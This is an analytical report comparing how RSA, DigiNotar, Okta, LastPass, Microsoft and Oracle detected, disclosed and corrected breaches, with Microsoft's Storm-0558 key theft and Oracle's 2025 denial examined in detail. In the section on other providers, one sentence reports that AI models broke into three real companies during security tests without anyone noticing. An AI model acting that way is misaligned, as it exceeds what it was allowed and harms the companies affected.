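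This worked because the intruders could forge a login but still had to open the mail. CISA, the US government's cyber defence agency, later re-enacted the theft and concluded that the intruders couldn't have avoided leaving entries in this log.

The activity behind the alerts could have been innocent, and the rule had raised false alarms before. Staff rated the alerts moderate, investigated anyway and contacted Microsoft that Friday. By 19 June they had confirmed that the intruders had accessed six accounts, some belonging to people preparing the secretary of state's trip to Beijing. The department eventually counted 13 compromised accounts.

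Microsoft provided the MailItemsAccessed log only to customers who paid for a premium service. The State Department had it through an expensive government licence called G5, and few if any of the other victims had it. CISA and FBI (2023) advised other organisations that the log reveals activity that is otherwise hard to detect. But buying the log wasn't enough, because it is very large and few customers analysed it closely. The State Department, by contrast, had spent three years learning what unusual mailbox activity looked like.

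Microsoft could have caught the intruders itself, since its servers were accepting tokens it had never issued. Where it can, Google records every token it issues in a database and accepts only those. Some other cloud companies add a private detail to their tokens so forgeries stand out. The Board thought a check for malformed tokens would probably have let Microsoft detect or stop the attack without a customer's help.

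### Ten days to recognise the key

At first Microsoft assumed that the intruders had stolen genuine tokens, probably by infecting the customer's devices. Other victims lost time because of Microsoft's mistake. On Microsoft's advice, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) spent the first two days of its investigation collecting as many of the victims' devices as it could. Okta made much the same assumption about 1Password that autumn.

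Microsoft's analysts then noticed that the intruders' credentials didn't match any tokens in the company's own logs (Microsoft, 2023). On 26 June they found the signature of the 2016 consumer key. Microsoft investigated overnight, and by the end of the next day it was confident that the intruders had forged tokens with a stolen key. It gave the incident its highest urgency rating.

The unusual signature also helped Microsoft find the victims. None of its own systems signed business tokens with a consumer key, so every token of that kind in the logs had to be a forgery. But the search could go back only as far as the logs. Microsoft dates the first access to 15 May, 32 days before the State Department's report. The Board heard that the intrusion may have begun earlier, because logs were normally kept for 30 days.

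The Board and Microsoft give different dates for shutting the intruders out. The Board says Microsoft cancelled the key on 24 June, which by the Board's own account was two days before Microsoft discovered the misuse. Microsoft says it stopped business email from accepting tokens signed with the key on 27 June, replaced the key on 29 June and blocked the remaining consumer tokens on 3 July. Microsoft's dates make more sense because they all fall after the discovery.

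If Microsoft's recognition of the theft is dated to 26 June, detection took 42 days, and the first outside warning came after 32 days. The notification delay is harder to define. Microsoft told a British organisation on 19 June that it was a victim, a week before Microsoft knew that its own key was involved. It publicly disclosed the key on 11 July, 15 days after recognising the theft. The delay is zero if telling victims they were breached counts as notification, and at most 15 days if customers also had to learn that the fault was Microsoft's.

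### What the other victims learned

On 23 June, Microsoft told the Commerce Department that intruders had taken data two days earlier. Logs that Microsoft supplied later showed that the intruders had first got in on 6 June, so the department had 17 days of activity to investigate rather than the two that the first report had suggested.

Commerce tried to assess the damage itself. Microsoft switched on the premium log, but it captured only new activity, because Commerce hadn't had the right licence for Microsoft to collect the older entries. Microsoft also said some of its own findings came from internal logs that its teams used to watch intruders. Commerce asked for those logs, partly to check whether the intruders had reached its subordinate bureaus. Microsoft gave it portions of a different log and a list of internet addresses to search for, which was not enough for a complete assessment.

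The older premium log entries didn't exist, so nobody could have handed them over. Microsoft had internal logs, but Commerce had to rely on the company's reading of them.

British victims had the same difficulty. Microsoft first reported three affected accounts to the NCSC and later found more. Without the premium log, the NCSC couldn't verify what Microsoft said about earlier activity.

Microsoft also had trouble reaching individuals. It sent text messages, emails and pop-ups in its login app, but some people took them for spam. Don Bacon, a member of Congress, thought an email asking him to change his password looked fraudulent. He changed it without using the link, but didn't learn that someone had broken into his account until the FBI told him a month later. The FBI eventually contacted every account owner it could identify. At first, privacy law also prevented Microsoft from telling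 government agencies which of their employees' personal email accounts had been broken into.

Microsoft was also slow to involve CISA. It didn't yet know the cause and was reluctant to share data until it was more certain. CISA eventually contacted Microsoft, which then gave it detailed briefings.

### From "acquired" to a crash dump

On 11 July Microsoft (2023) announced that Storm-0558 had used an "acquired" consumer signing key to forge tokens and had reached email at about 25 organisations. It told customers that they didn't need to do anything and that those it had not contacted were unaffected. Microsoft's *Mitigation for China-based threat actor activity*, published the same day, acknowledged that a customer had alerted it. The Board says that Microsoft publicly named the Commerce Department as a victim without warning it first, although the current versions of the two posts do not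 name the department.

This was a better first notice than RSA's, because Microsoft said what kind of secret the intruders had and what they had done with it. Microsoft also based its reassurance to other customers on a real search. The notice was weaker on what else the key could have opened. Researchers at Wiz, a cloud security company, concluded ten days later that it could sign tokens for many kinds of application besides email. CISA reviewed Microsoft's statements and wanted to know more about the key's reach and whether the intruders could have obtained other keys. Microsoft's more technical post of 14 July was confusing about the cause, because the company announced that it had "identified the root cause" but wrote further down that it was still investigating how the group got the key.

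On 6 September Microsoft announced that its investigation "has concluded" and published an explanation. It wrote that a system that signed consumer tokens had crashed in April 2021 and saved a crash dump, a snapshot of the program's memory that engineers use to find faults. The snapshot should not have included the key, but a timing error let the key in. Staff then moved the snapshot to a less protected network for debugging. Storm-0558 later took over the account of an engineer who had access to that network.

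The table compares this account with the Microsoft correction of 12 March 2024.

| Step | September 2023 | March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| The crash dump contained the key | Presented as a finding | Microsoft has found no such dump |
| A timing error contributed | It let the key into the dump | It affected only whether the dump could leave the secure system |
| Staff moved the dump to the debugging network | Presented as a finding, in line with standard practice | Not prohibited at the time, so it could have happened |
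| Storm-0558 took the key from there | "Most probable", but no logs survive | Still the leading hypothesis, with no mention of a dump |

In September Microsoft expressed doubt only about the last step of its explanation. It wrote three times, while describing the earlier steps, that "this issue has been corrected". A customer would reasonably have concluded that Microsoft had found and fixed the flaw.

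Many specialists were impressed. The Stack quotes Jake Williams, a former National Security Agency employee, as saying the post had "reset the bar" for transparency about incidents. Wiz's *Storm-0558 Update* applauded Microsoft's openness but complained that the post raised as many questions as it answered. The explanation was easy to believe because it was technically detailed and embarrassing to Microsoft, and companies don't usually invent embarrassing details. But Microsoft had only worked out that such a leak was technically possible, and had found no evidence that it had happened.

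### Six months without a correction

Microsoft told the Board in November 2023 that it had realised soon after publication that the post was inaccurate. By then it considered the crash dump theory no more likely than its others, and it was still debating whether to publish an update.

Microsoft said early in the review that the errors were "not material", but the Board kept asking about them. In a written answer, Microsoft said that explaining how it was considering an update would reveal privileged legal advice, and that it would reassess the post when the investigation was complete. On 5 March 2024 it promised an update in the "near future". It published the correction a week later, 188 days after the original post and eight days before the date on the Board's report.

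These exchanges only partly explain the delay. Microsoft thought the mistake was minor and wanted to finish investigating before it published again, and lawyers were evidently involved. The Board's questions probably sped up the correction, though Microsoft might eventually have published one without them.

Microsoft had some grounds for calling the errors immaterial. Its correction said that the number of victims was unchanged and that customers still didn't need to take any action. It had revoked the stolen key and issued new ones from a safer system. The mistaken crash-dump explanation had not led anyone to leave a password unchanged.

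But customers also had to decide how much sensitive material to keep with Microsoft. The Board argued convincingly that if Microsoft didn't know how the key had got out, it couldn't be sure that it had closed the route or that no other keys had got out the same way. In its September post, Microsoft understated the breach from the start by claiming more certainty than the evidence supported. From November at the latest, it was also leaving up a statement it knew was wrong.

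Even the correction was easy to miss, because Microsoft put it at the top of the September post but did not add it to the July ones. In August 2024 Microsoft updated the technical post of 14 July with Storm-0558's new name, Antique Typhoon, but left in the statement that it had "completed a comprehensive technical investigation" into the theft of the key.

The Board concluded that Microsoft did not know how or when Storm-0558 had obtained the key. Microsoft had drawn up 46 hypotheses, including a dishonest insider and a quantum computer able to break the encryption, and was still investigating them nine months after the discovery. The best lead was a 2021 intrusion in which Storm-0558 entered Microsoft's corporate network through an engineer whose company Microsoft had bought, then looked for documents about Microsoft's identity systems. Microsoft believes the two intrusions are connected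 but has no direct evidence.

No later finding has settled the matter. In April 2025, Microsoft (2025) still described its improvements as protection against the attack methods "that we suspect the actor used". The completion delay, counted from the first notices in June 2023, has therefore not ended.

### The Board's recommendations and Microsoft's reforms

Infosecurity Magazine's *Cyber Safety Review Board Report Slams Microsoft Security Failures* dates the report's publication to 2 April 2024. The Board called the intrusion preventable and Microsoft's security culture inadequate. Several of its 25 recommendations would have helped the customers who were waiting for answers:

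- Cloud providers should log all access to customers' business data, including access by the provider itself. Customers should get these logs free, and providers should keep them for at least six months.
- They should log all access to signing keys and keep those records for at least two years after a key expires.
- At the start of an investigation, they should tell customers what they don't know as well as what they do, and they should promptly correct significant errors.
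- With the government and phone makers, they should develop an alert for serious break-ins that victims won't mistake for spam.

The Board also wanted CISA to check each year which security practices the major providers followed, and to publish the results, naming any company that refused to answer.

Microsoft deserves credit for cooperating with the review. The Board thanked it for its "full cooperation" and believed the company had answered every question as well as it could. Microsoft itself made the admission about the September post. At a June 2024 hearing, Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Committee on Homeland Security, acknowledged the cooperation but said Congress would expect it of any similar company (the committee's hearing record, *A Cascade of Security Failures*, 2025).

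Microsoft's president accepted responsibility for every issue in the Board's report. In *Microsoft’s work to strengthen cybersecurity protection*, he told the committee that the company was acting on all 16 recommendations that applied to it and would tie part of its top executives' pay to security (Smith, 2024). By the time of the report, Microsoft had also begun offering detailed logs at no extra charge.

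Microsoft's most relevant reforms concern its signing keys. TechTarget's *Microsoft issues first Secure Future Initiative report* describes a new system that automatically creates, stores and replaces the keys in hardware security modules, the same kind of device that DigiNotar used. In April 2025, The Hacker News' *Microsoft Secures MSA Signing* reported that Microsoft had moved its consumer signing service to confidential virtual machines, which use special hardware to shield a program's memory. SecurityWeek reported that five of the wider programme's 28 objectives were nearly complete and that Microsoft had made significant progress on 11. The work was still under way when Microsoft published its *July 2026 SFI progress report*.

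Microsoft reported these figures itself, but the changes address real weaknesses. With automatic replacement, a key from 2016 should not still work in 2023. But if the thief used a route that Microsoft never identified, nobody can confirm that the reforms have closed it.

### Midnight Blizzard

In late November 2023, while Microsoft was deciding what to do about the September post, a different group broke in. The American and British governments identify this group, Midnight Blizzard, as part of Russia's foreign intelligence service. It took over an old test account with a password spray, which tries common passwords on many accounts. The group then used that account's permissions to read the email of senior executives and security and legal staff.

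Microsoft detected the group on 12 January 2024, six or seven weeks after the intrusion began. According to Microsoft's *Form 8-K* (2024), a filing for investors, the company removed the group's access to the email accounts about a day later. On 19 January it publicly disclosed that the intruders had copied some emails and attachments from a "very small percentage" of corporate accounts. Microsoft (2024) added that it had so far found no evidence that they had reached "customer environments, production systems, source code, or AI systems", and promised to notify customers if they needed to act.

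Seven weeks later the breach looked considerably larger. On 8 March Microsoft's *Form 8-K/A*, an amended filing, disclosed that the group had used information from the stolen emails to get, or try to get, into source code and internal systems, and that the attack was continuing. Microsoft (2024) said the same day that some of the emails contained secrets customers had shared with it, and that the group was trying to use them. Fortune (2024) reported that Microsoft was still trying to evict the intruders.

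The wider scope doesn't prove that Microsoft understated the breach in January. Microsoft said in the amended filing that it learned of the further access after the first filing, and some of that access may also have happened after the first filing. Smith testified that Russian intelligence hackers used to withdraw when discovered, but had recently begun to fight for control of the system instead.

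Microsoft could still have given its customers a more useful warning in January. It knew that a spy agency had copied emails and attachments from its security staff, and customers sometimes email passwords and access keys to their suppliers. It could have advised customers to replace any secret they had ever emailed to Microsoft, even before it knew which messages the agency had taken.

The case of the US Department of Veterans Affairs shows what this might have prevented. *Government says Veterans Affairs and State Departments were swept up* (Gorrivan, Tarabay and Gorelick, 2024) reported that the intruders used a login from the stolen emails to enter one of the department's test systems in Microsoft's cloud around January. They stayed for one second, probably to see whether the login worked. Microsoft notified the department in March, at least seven weeks after detecting the breach, and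 the department then changed its passwords. It found no further loss, but the intruders had a working login in the meantime.

CISA issued emergency directive *ED 24-02* on 2 April, 74 days after Microsoft's first notice. The directive called the theft of agencies' correspondence a "grave and unacceptable risk" and ordered the affected agencies to work out what their stolen emails contained and replace any exposed logins. CISA (2024) made it public on 11 April and warned that organisations outside the federal government might be affected too.

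In late June, more than five months after detecting the breach, Microsoft was still notifying customers that the group had taken their emails. CIO Dive reported that some recipients asked on social media whether the notices were phishing. Microsoft let customers see the stolen messages, which was useful, but it was slow to do so. It told the public about the breach seven days after detecting it, but took more than 160 days to notify the last known group of customers.

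Microsoft's January assurance had specifically mentioned AI systems, but in March the company said only that it had found no evidence of a compromise of "Microsoft-hosted customer-facing systems". This may have been only a change of phrasing, and nothing suggests that the group reached any AI models. Still, a lab with model weights on Microsoft's machines could not have told from the March notice whether the January assurance still held.

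## How do the five companies compare when timed the same way?

The five companies had seven breaches in total, with two each at Okta and Microsoft. The table gives delays in days and dates recognition from each provider's own conclusion. The LastPass row covers only the theft of customers' vaults.

| Breach | First known access | Recognition | First customer notice | Substantially correct account | Detection delay | Notification delay | Completion delay | Who noticed first |
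|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA, 2011 | Unknown; perhaps 28 Feb | 16 Mar | 17 Mar | None | Unknown; perhaps 16 | 1 | Open | An RSA employee |
| DigiNotar, 2011 | 17 June | 19 July | 30 Aug | 5 Sept | 32 | 42 | 6 | DigiNotar's daily check |
| Okta, 2022 | 16 Jan | 22 Mar | 22 Mar | April | 65 | 0 | 10–39 | Okta's own alert, 20 Jan |
| Okta, 2023 | 28 Sept | 16 Oct | 19 Oct | 28 Nov | 18 | 3 | 40 | 1Password, a customer, 29 Sept |
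| LastPass vaults, 2022 | 12 Aug | 2 Nov | 30 Nov | 1 Mar 2023 | 82 | 28 | 91 | An automatic AWS alert, 15 Oct |
| Microsoft signing key, 2023 | 15 May or earlier | 26 June | 19 June to 11 July | None | 42 or more | 0–15 | Open | The State Department, 15 June |
| Microsoft corporate email, 2023–24 | Late Nov | 12 Jan | 19 Jan | 8 Mar at the earliest | About 45 | 7 | 49 or more | Microsoft |

RSA's first date, 28 February, is the least well supported, as it comes from an outsider's timeline. The Register's *RSA breach leaks data for hacking SecurID tokens* (2011) describes the company's first letter as undated, and a reader commenting on Mohan's post noted that it gave no proper time frame for the attack. If the same intruders caused the mid-February incident that Curry remembered, the detection delay was about a month.

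DigiNotar's completion delay is six days if the interim report counts as the full account, and nearly a year if only the final one does. Hoogstraaten and colleagues dated the final report 13 August 2012, 349 days after the first notice, and CIO Australia later reported that the Dutch interior ministry had published it. Six days seems the better figure, because by 5 September 2011 customers knew enough to stop trusting any DigiNotar certificate.

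The table leaves out the mistaken June date for DigiNotar's recognition, which l33tdawg (2011), in *Operation Black Tulip*, also repeated.

The 49-day figure for Microsoft's email breach is a minimum because Microsoft was still notifying customers in late June, 160 days after the first notice (BNN Bloomberg, 2024).

### The longest wait

The completion delay was the longest of the three delays in five of the seven breaches. It never ended for RSA or Microsoft's signing key. It was clearly the longest for Okta in 2023, and narrowly the longest for LastPass and Microsoft's email. DigiNotar's longest delay was in notifying customers. Okta's longest delay in 2022 was in detecting the breach, although 61 of those days would count as a notification delay if Okta should have recognised the breach from its alert on 20 January.

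Every provider except DigiNotar and LastPass sent a first notice within about two weeks of recognising the breach. Those two would have broken a rule requiring notice within 14 days of recognition, as would Microsoft in 2023, by one day, on the strictest reading. The rule would not have made any of the notices more accurate. Customers usually waited longer for an accurate account after the first notice than they had waited for the notice itself, so a customer who plans only for a late first notice is unprepared for the longer wait.

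Counting from first access to first notice avoids any argument about when the provider recognised the breach. By that count, customers went without notice for perhaps 17 days at RSA, 21 at Okta in 2023, 35 to 57 for Microsoft's signing key and about 52 for the breach of its email. The figure was 65 days for Okta in 2022, 74 for DigiNotar and 110 for LastPass.

### Two cases where the date matters

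Okta in 2023 and LastPass look very different depending on which event counts as recognition.

| Recognition dated from | Detection delay | Notification delay | Completion delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Okta: its own finding | 28 Sept to 16 Oct = 18 | 16 Oct to 19 Oct = 3 | 19 Oct to 28 Nov = 40 |
| Okta: 1Password's warning | 28 Sept to 29 Sept = 1 | 29 Sept to 19 Oct = 20 | 19 Oct to 28 Nov = 40 |
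| LastPass: the November recognition | 12 Aug to 2 Nov = 82 | 2 Nov to 30 Nov = 28 | 30 Nov to 1 Mar = 91 |
| LastPass: the August alert | 4 at most | 11 Aug to 25 Aug = 14 | 25 Aug to 1 Mar = 188 |

For Okta, the choice only moves days from one column to another. Customers waited 21 days for a notice either way, but Okta looks slow to detect in the first row and slow to tell in the second. (It told one targeted customer on 18 October, a day before the general notice, according to Bradbury's timeline.)

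The second row is probably too harsh, because Okta's security team responded to the first warning by meeting 1Password on four consecutive days, starting the day of the report. 3 October is a fairer date for when Okta should have known, because BeyondTrust had ruled out the innocent explanations by then. That date gives a detection delay of 5 days and a notification delay of 16.

The choice also changes which LastPass notice counts as the first, because the August notice concerned only the source code. The November date is still the better measure of how long customers' passwords were exposed.

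Even for the second break-in alone, the start date is open to argument. The ICO's *Penalty Notice LastPass UK Limited* (2025) says that LastPass became aware of the intruder on 15 October, the day of the first AWS alert, but the ICO counted the 72-hour deadline from 27 November. A third possible date is 2 November. The delay is 46 days from 15 October, 28 from 2 November, or 3 from 27 November. The ICO had a legal reason to use the latest date, because the deadline concerns personal data and not intrusions in general. But a company could delay the start of the 72 hours by being slow to find out what an intruder had taken.

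### Who raised the alarm

Customers alerted Okta to its 2023 breach and Microsoft to the one involving its stolen key. Both providers first suspected a problem on the customer's side and took ten days or more to find the fault in their own systems. The customers had noticed a misused login, but because they couldn't see how the intruder had got it, they couldn't prove whose fault it was.

In the other five breaches, the provider had its own warning. RSA and Microsoft's email team recognised theirs and acted on it fairly quickly. In 2022, Okta passed its alert to the contractor and waited for a report. LastPass misjudged the risk from a stolen key in August and sent the October alert to the wrong team. DigiNotar acted on its daily check but wrongly concluded that it had found every false certificate.

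Outsiders played a larger part in making breaches public, prompting the disclosure in four of the seven. DigiNotar made its first statement only after an Iranian user reported the Google certificate, and Okta made its first statement in 2022 after the intruders published screenshots. The other two are the cases that customers reported. RSA, LastPass and Microsoft (in January 2024) seem to have disclosed their breaches without such prompting.

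### What the notices got wrong

In *Breach of Trust*, Carr (2011) compared RSA's statements about what the intruders took, how much they took, and whom the theft affected. Carr wrote that the result "isn't pretty". The same questions apply to the other companies, but they don't cover mistakes about the cause, unsupported reassurance, or periods when a company said nothing.

The last column of the table below is a judgement about what the provider knew at the time. "Knowledge" means people at the company already had the missing or contrary fact. "Carelessness" means the company could have checked, or claimed less, with the evidence it had. "Honest uncertainty" means a careful company could have written the same thing.

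| Kind | Statement or omission | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Too few customers | Okta, October 2023: customers it had not contacted were unaffected | Carelessness |
| Too few customers | Microsoft, June 2023: three British accounts, later more | Honest uncertainty |
| Too little data | RSA: "certain information" | Knowledge |
| Too little data | DigiNotar's parent: "at least one" missed certificate, with no mention of the 332 revoked | Knowledge |
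| Too little data | LastPass, August and September 2022: source code, with no mention of stolen credentials | Knowledge |
| Too little data | Microsoft, January 2024: no evidence of access to source code | Honest uncertainty |
| Reassurance beyond the evidence | DigiNotar's parent: government work "completely unaffected" | Carelessness at best |
| Reassurance beyond the evidence | Okta, March 2022: an "unsuccessful" attempt | Carelessness |
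| Reassurance beyond the evidence | LastPass, September 2022: passwords "safe in our care" | Carelessness |
| Wrong cause | Okta, 2023: probably malware or phishing at 1Password | Honest uncertainty, then carelessness from 3 October |
| Wrong cause | Microsoft, September 2023: a crash dump contained the key | Carelessness, then knowledge by November |
| Silence | DigiNotar, July and August 2011 | Knowledge |
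| Silence | Okta, January to March 2022 | Carelessness |

Some of these judgements are close. Microsoft gets the benefit of the doubt for its January 2024 notice because it wrote in March that it had seen the intruders using the stolen information "in recent weeks", which fits its claim that it learned of the wider access later. Okta doesn't get the benefit of the doubt for its 2023 notice because it had discovered a gap in its logs the day before issuing it. The table omits Okta's first estimate of 366 affected customers in 2022 because Okta presented that number as a maximum, though it was far too high.

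A company can know something without intending to deceive, and the person writing its notice may not know everything the company does. LastPass's incident team had made a list of the stolen credentials, but it isn't clear whether Toubba had seen it. The ICO made no finding on the notices either way, so "carelessness" in the LastPass row is a separate judgement.

Most of the entries marked "knowledge" are omissions. RSA, DigiNotar's parent and LastPass all left out something the company knew, and what they did publish on those points can be defended as literally true. None of the seven is a clear case of a provider publishing a sentence it already knew was false. Microsoft came closest, by leaving its crash-dump explanation uncorrected for about four months after telling the Cyber Safety Review Board that the explanation was wrong. A customer checking a notice for false statements would therefore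 have missed most of what the companies held back. The customer would have learned more by asking which of Carr's three questions the notice failed to answer.

### What customers could have prevented

The longest delays didn't always do the most harm. Okta's customers waited 65 days in 2022 and apparently lost nothing. In 2023 they waited only 21 days, but intruders hijacked sessions at five companies. The harm depended more on what the stolen secret gave access to and whether anyone other than the provider could notice the breach.

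The clearest avoidable harm was at DigiNotar. In August, attackers intercepted Google users' connections from roughly 300,000 internet addresses. If browser makers had stopped trusting DigiNotar in July, the interception would have failed in any browser that had received the update.

LastPass customers could have changed their stored passwords and moved their cryptocurrency to new wallets. Thieves probably opened some of the vaults, but the wording of LastPass's notice may have mattered more than its lateness. The $150 million theft that American investigators connected to a password manager breach took place 404 days after LastPass admitted that someone had copied the vaults. The victim had time to move the money, but LastPass had told most customers that they did not need to do anything. A plain warning about seed phrases in December 2022 might well have prevented that loss, even though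 it would have come four months after the vaults were copied.

The total loss is uncertain. ComplianceHub's *The LastPass ICO Fine* claims $438 million in cryptocurrency losses, well above the sums that investigators have publicly traced. The ICO counted about 37,500 British customers who deleted their accounts in the year or so after the November notice, and 150 who cancelled and cited the breach. It took this as evidence of distress, and thought the breach likely explained a significant share of the extra cancellations.

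After Microsoft's email breach, customers needed to replace any password or access key they had emailed to the company. In January Microsoft was notifying employees whose mailboxes the intruders had read, but customers who had written to those employees could not tell whether their own messages had been stolen. According to CISA's emergency directive, the intruders used login details from the emails to break into, or try to break into, customers' systems, as they did at Veterans Affairs.

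Microsoft's warning allowed the Peace Corps, an American government agency, to fix a weakness, according to Fortune (2024). The article also reports that the breach exposed more than a dozen state agencies and public universities in Texas. None of the other federal agencies Bloomberg asked said the breach had affected them, so the known harm is small. But an agency that had lost something sensitive might not have told a reporter.

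The stolen signing key is a different case because only Microsoft could cancel it. The intruders kept reading mail while Microsoft was looking for the wrong cause. The State Department had warned Microsoft on 16 June. But according to the Board, State told the FBI that someone had been in its mailboxes until 20 June, and Microsoft's first report to the Commerce Department dated the theft of Commerce's data to 21 June. The Board also mentions six more State accounts between 21 and 24 June, though it isn't clear whether the intruders accessed them on those dates or the access was discovered then.

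A faster diagnosis would probably have prevented some of this. Earlier notice might also have helped, since Commerce suspended the affected mailboxes once it knew, but Microsoft would first have had to identify Commerce as a victim. The later mistake about the crash dump caused no known theft.

RSA's customers could have replaced their tokens or restricted remote access. If RSA had said clearly that the seeds might have been stolen, Lockheed Martin would have had a much stronger reason to do so in the 65 days before its network was attacked. The confirmed harm was that Lockheed had to fight off the attack and replace thousands of tokens.

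At Okta in 2023, the missing step was a request to end the sessions recorded in uploaded files. Making that request on 3 October might have prevented up to three of the five hijackings. This estimate is based on Bradbury's timeline, which dates the reports rather than the attacks, but Cloudflare's hijacking was certainly one of the three.

If Okta had disclosed its 2022 breach sooner, its customers could have checked their logs two months earlier, but the two whose accounts the intruders had opened would have found no changes in them.

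## Does the pattern hold for other providers, including those that serve AI labs?

The breaches at RSA, DigiNotar, Okta, LastPass and Microsoft are notorious partly because the companies disclosed them badly, so these cases can't show how often trust providers tell customers about a breach late or understate it.

A made-up example shows how large the distortion could be. Suppose intruders break into 1,000 providers, and 100 of those providers mislead their customers. Half of the misleading providers become well known for the breach, but only 2% of the honest ones do. The well-known providers then include 50 that misled customers and 18 that did not, so about 74% of them misled customers, compared with 10% of all breached providers.

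Lists of breaches also undercount, because they leave out those that nobody has noticed. In July 2026 Anthropic found that its models had broken into three real companies during security tests. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), neither Anthropic nor the three companies had noticed until Anthropic reviewed its records that week.

### Detection times across many victims

Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) has the best recent figures on detection, covering the targeted attacks that the firm investigated in 2025. Intruders had been inside for a median of 14 days when the victim found out, up from 11 days a year earlier. Victims found the first evidence themselves in 52% of cases. An outside organisation told them in 34%, and the attackers told them in the other 14%, as attackers normally do when they want a ransom.

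The time varied widely by type of attack. The breakdown by who noticed comes from a longform.social summary of the Mandiant report.

| Attacks Mandiant investigated in 2025 | Days before detection |
|---|---|
| All | 14 (median) |
| Victim noticed | 9 (median) |
| Outsider told the victim | 25 (median) |
| Espionage | 122 (median) |
| Attacks using BRICKSTORM, a hidden backdoor program | 393 (average) |

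The median detection delay for the seven breaches at the five notorious companies was about 42 days, three times Mandiant's overall figure. Customers alerted the company in two of the seven cases (29%). That is close to Mandiant's 34%, but seven cases are too few for the comparison to mean much.

Mandiant's clients are not a random sample either. They had all learned of an attack and hired a specialist firm to investigate. They came from more than 16 industries, with technology companies the largest group, and most were probably not trust providers.

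For a frontier lab, 122 days is probably a better estimate of detection delay than 14, because a government that stole model weights would want to stay hidden. None of the seven breaches took that long to detect. In the BRICKSTORM cases, companies that kept logs for the standard 90 days could not find out how the intruders first got in. Mandiant also describes attackers who copy a virtual machine's disk directly from the storage layer underneath it, without touching the customer's operating system or security software. A lab whose weights were on such a disk would be unlikely to see the copying in its own logs.

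Verizon, the American telecoms company, publishes a much larger dataset. The 2026 edition covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches in 145 countries, according to ThaiCERT's *Verizon DBIR Report Reveals AI Assisted Exploitation and Cyberattacks* (2026). Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) reports that 48% of the breaches involved a third party, such as a supplier. That share rose by 60% in a year, from about 30%, so more victims now depend on someone else to tell them what happened.

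These figures cover how intruders got in and how long they went unnoticed. They don't measure how long suppliers took to tell their customers, or whether the notices were accurate. Slow detection is fairly common, but the rate of late or understated notices is unknown. More cases can at least show whether the behaviour is confined to the five companies.

### Oracle's denial in March 2025

On 20 March 2025, someone using the name rose87168 offered nearly six million records for sale on a criminal forum. The seller posted a list of 140,000 customers' domain names and claimed to have taken the records from Oracle Cloud's login servers. FINRA's *Cybersecurity Alert*, a warning from the body that regulates American brokerage firms, lists encrypted passwords, password hashes and key files among the advertised data. A hash is a scrambled form of a password. A thief can't simply reverse it but can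 test guesses against it, much as the LastPass thieves could with vaults.

A day later CloudSEK, a security company, reported that the samples contained what the seller had advertised. It thought the hacker might have used a known flaw in Oracle's login software.

Oracle rejected all of this. "There has been no breach of Oracle Cloud," a spokesperson said, as quoted in ITPro's *Oracle breach claims spark war of words with security researchers*. Oracle told customers the same thing and added that no Oracle Cloud customers had "experienced a breach or lost any data".

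Alon Gal of the security company Hudson Rock obtained 10,000 records from the seller and asked clients who appeared in them whether the accounts were real. Techzine's *Oracle hack* reported that three had confirmed that they were. Some of the organisations also told Hudson Rock that the data came from a live production system.

While Oracle was still denying the breach, the brokerage regulator FINRA emailed a warning to the firms whose domain names were on the seller's list. The warning was useful even though FINRA based it on a criminal's advertisement and told the firms it could not confirm the claims.

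### Private calls, then a letter

Around the start of April, Oracle staff began telling some clients that there had been a break-in after all. Insurance Journal's *Oracle Tells Clients of Second Recent Hack, Log-In Data Stolen* (2025), a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources, says the staff told clients that an attacker had entered a "legacy environment", taken usernames, passkeys and encrypted passwords, and demanded money. They also said that the FBI and the security firm CrowdStrike were investigating, and that they thought the risk was small because nobody had used the system for eight years.

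Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher, wrote that several Oracle customers had told him the company would confirm the breach only orally. Security Boulevard's *Oracle Hack* (2025) quotes his complaint that "they will not write anything down". Without a written statement, a customer has nothing to show its managers or regulator, or to compare with a later version.

In a letter of 7 April, quoted in SecurityWeek's *Oracle Faces Mounting Criticism as It Notifies Customers of Hack*, Oracle admitted that a hacker "did access and publish user names from two obsolete servers". It insisted that these servers had never been part of Oracle Cloud Infrastructure (OCI), its current cloud service, and that nobody had broken into OCI. It also said that the hacker had exposed no usable passwords, because the passwords on the two servers were encrypted or hashed.

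### What "Oracle Cloud" covered

The letter also defined "Oracle Cloud", referring to "the Oracle Cloud—also known as Oracle Cloud Infrastructure or OCI", as quoted in *Oracle confirms the hack of two obsolete servers hacked* (Paganini, 2025). In its March statement, Oracle had used the name without explaining that it meant only OCI.

Beaumont thought Oracle's whole denial rested on a change of name. He argued that Oracle had renamed its older cloud services "Oracle Classic", and that the hacker had got into Classic. According to Techzine's summary of his point, Classic was still a cloud service that Oracle managed. A customer with accounts on the older service could therefore have read the March statement, believed that it covered them, and done nothing.

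Oracle did not say whether the two servers belonged to Classic, so Beaumont's explanation remains an inference, though it fits the letter's wording very well. Even if he is wrong about the product, Oracle denied a breach of one system without mentioning a breach of another, and most readers would have taken the denial to cover both. RSA had defined a "direct attack" just as narrowly in 2011.

The letter relied on a second narrow definition, this time of customer data. Oracle wrote that the hacker had not been able to access any. Max Solonski, a security specialist who received the letter, objected that user names could count as customer data too.

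Several basic facts remain in dispute.

| Question | Oracle's account | What others claim |
|---|---|---|
| Where did the hacker get in? | Two obsolete servers outside OCI | Oracle Classic, according to Beaumont |
| What did the hacker take? | In the letter, user names, with no usable passwords exposed; in private, passkeys too | Key files as well, according to the seller |
| How old was the data? | From a system unused for eight years | Some from 2024, according to a Bloomberg source, or from 2025, according to the seller |
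| When did the break-in start? | No public date | January 2025, according to the security company CybelAngel; mid-February, according to the seller |
| When did Oracle find out? | No public date | Late February, according to CybelAngel |

The age of the data matters most to customers, and the evidence on it is against Oracle. The hacker sent the news site BleepingComputer records from the end of 2024, and several Oracle customers confirmed to the site that samples of the leaked data were genuine. An old server can hold newer records, so the server's age is little reassurance.

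CybelAngel's dates would make the March denial much worse. If Oracle knew of the break-in by the end of February, it denied the breach three weeks after discovering it and took more than five weeks to notify customers in writing. If it learned of the breach only from the seller's post, the written notice took 18 days and the denial was careless rather than knowingly false. CybelAngel said its account was based on what Oracle had told customers, but Oracle has not published those dates. Oracle understated the breach in either case, and its letter did not end the completion delay because it left out how the hacker got in.

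Oracle had good reason to say that it had found no breach in OCI, since many customers used only that service. The seller also admitted to being unable to decrypt the passwords. But Oracle could have told customers at the same time that someone had stolen login details from older servers, which it did not say in writing until April.

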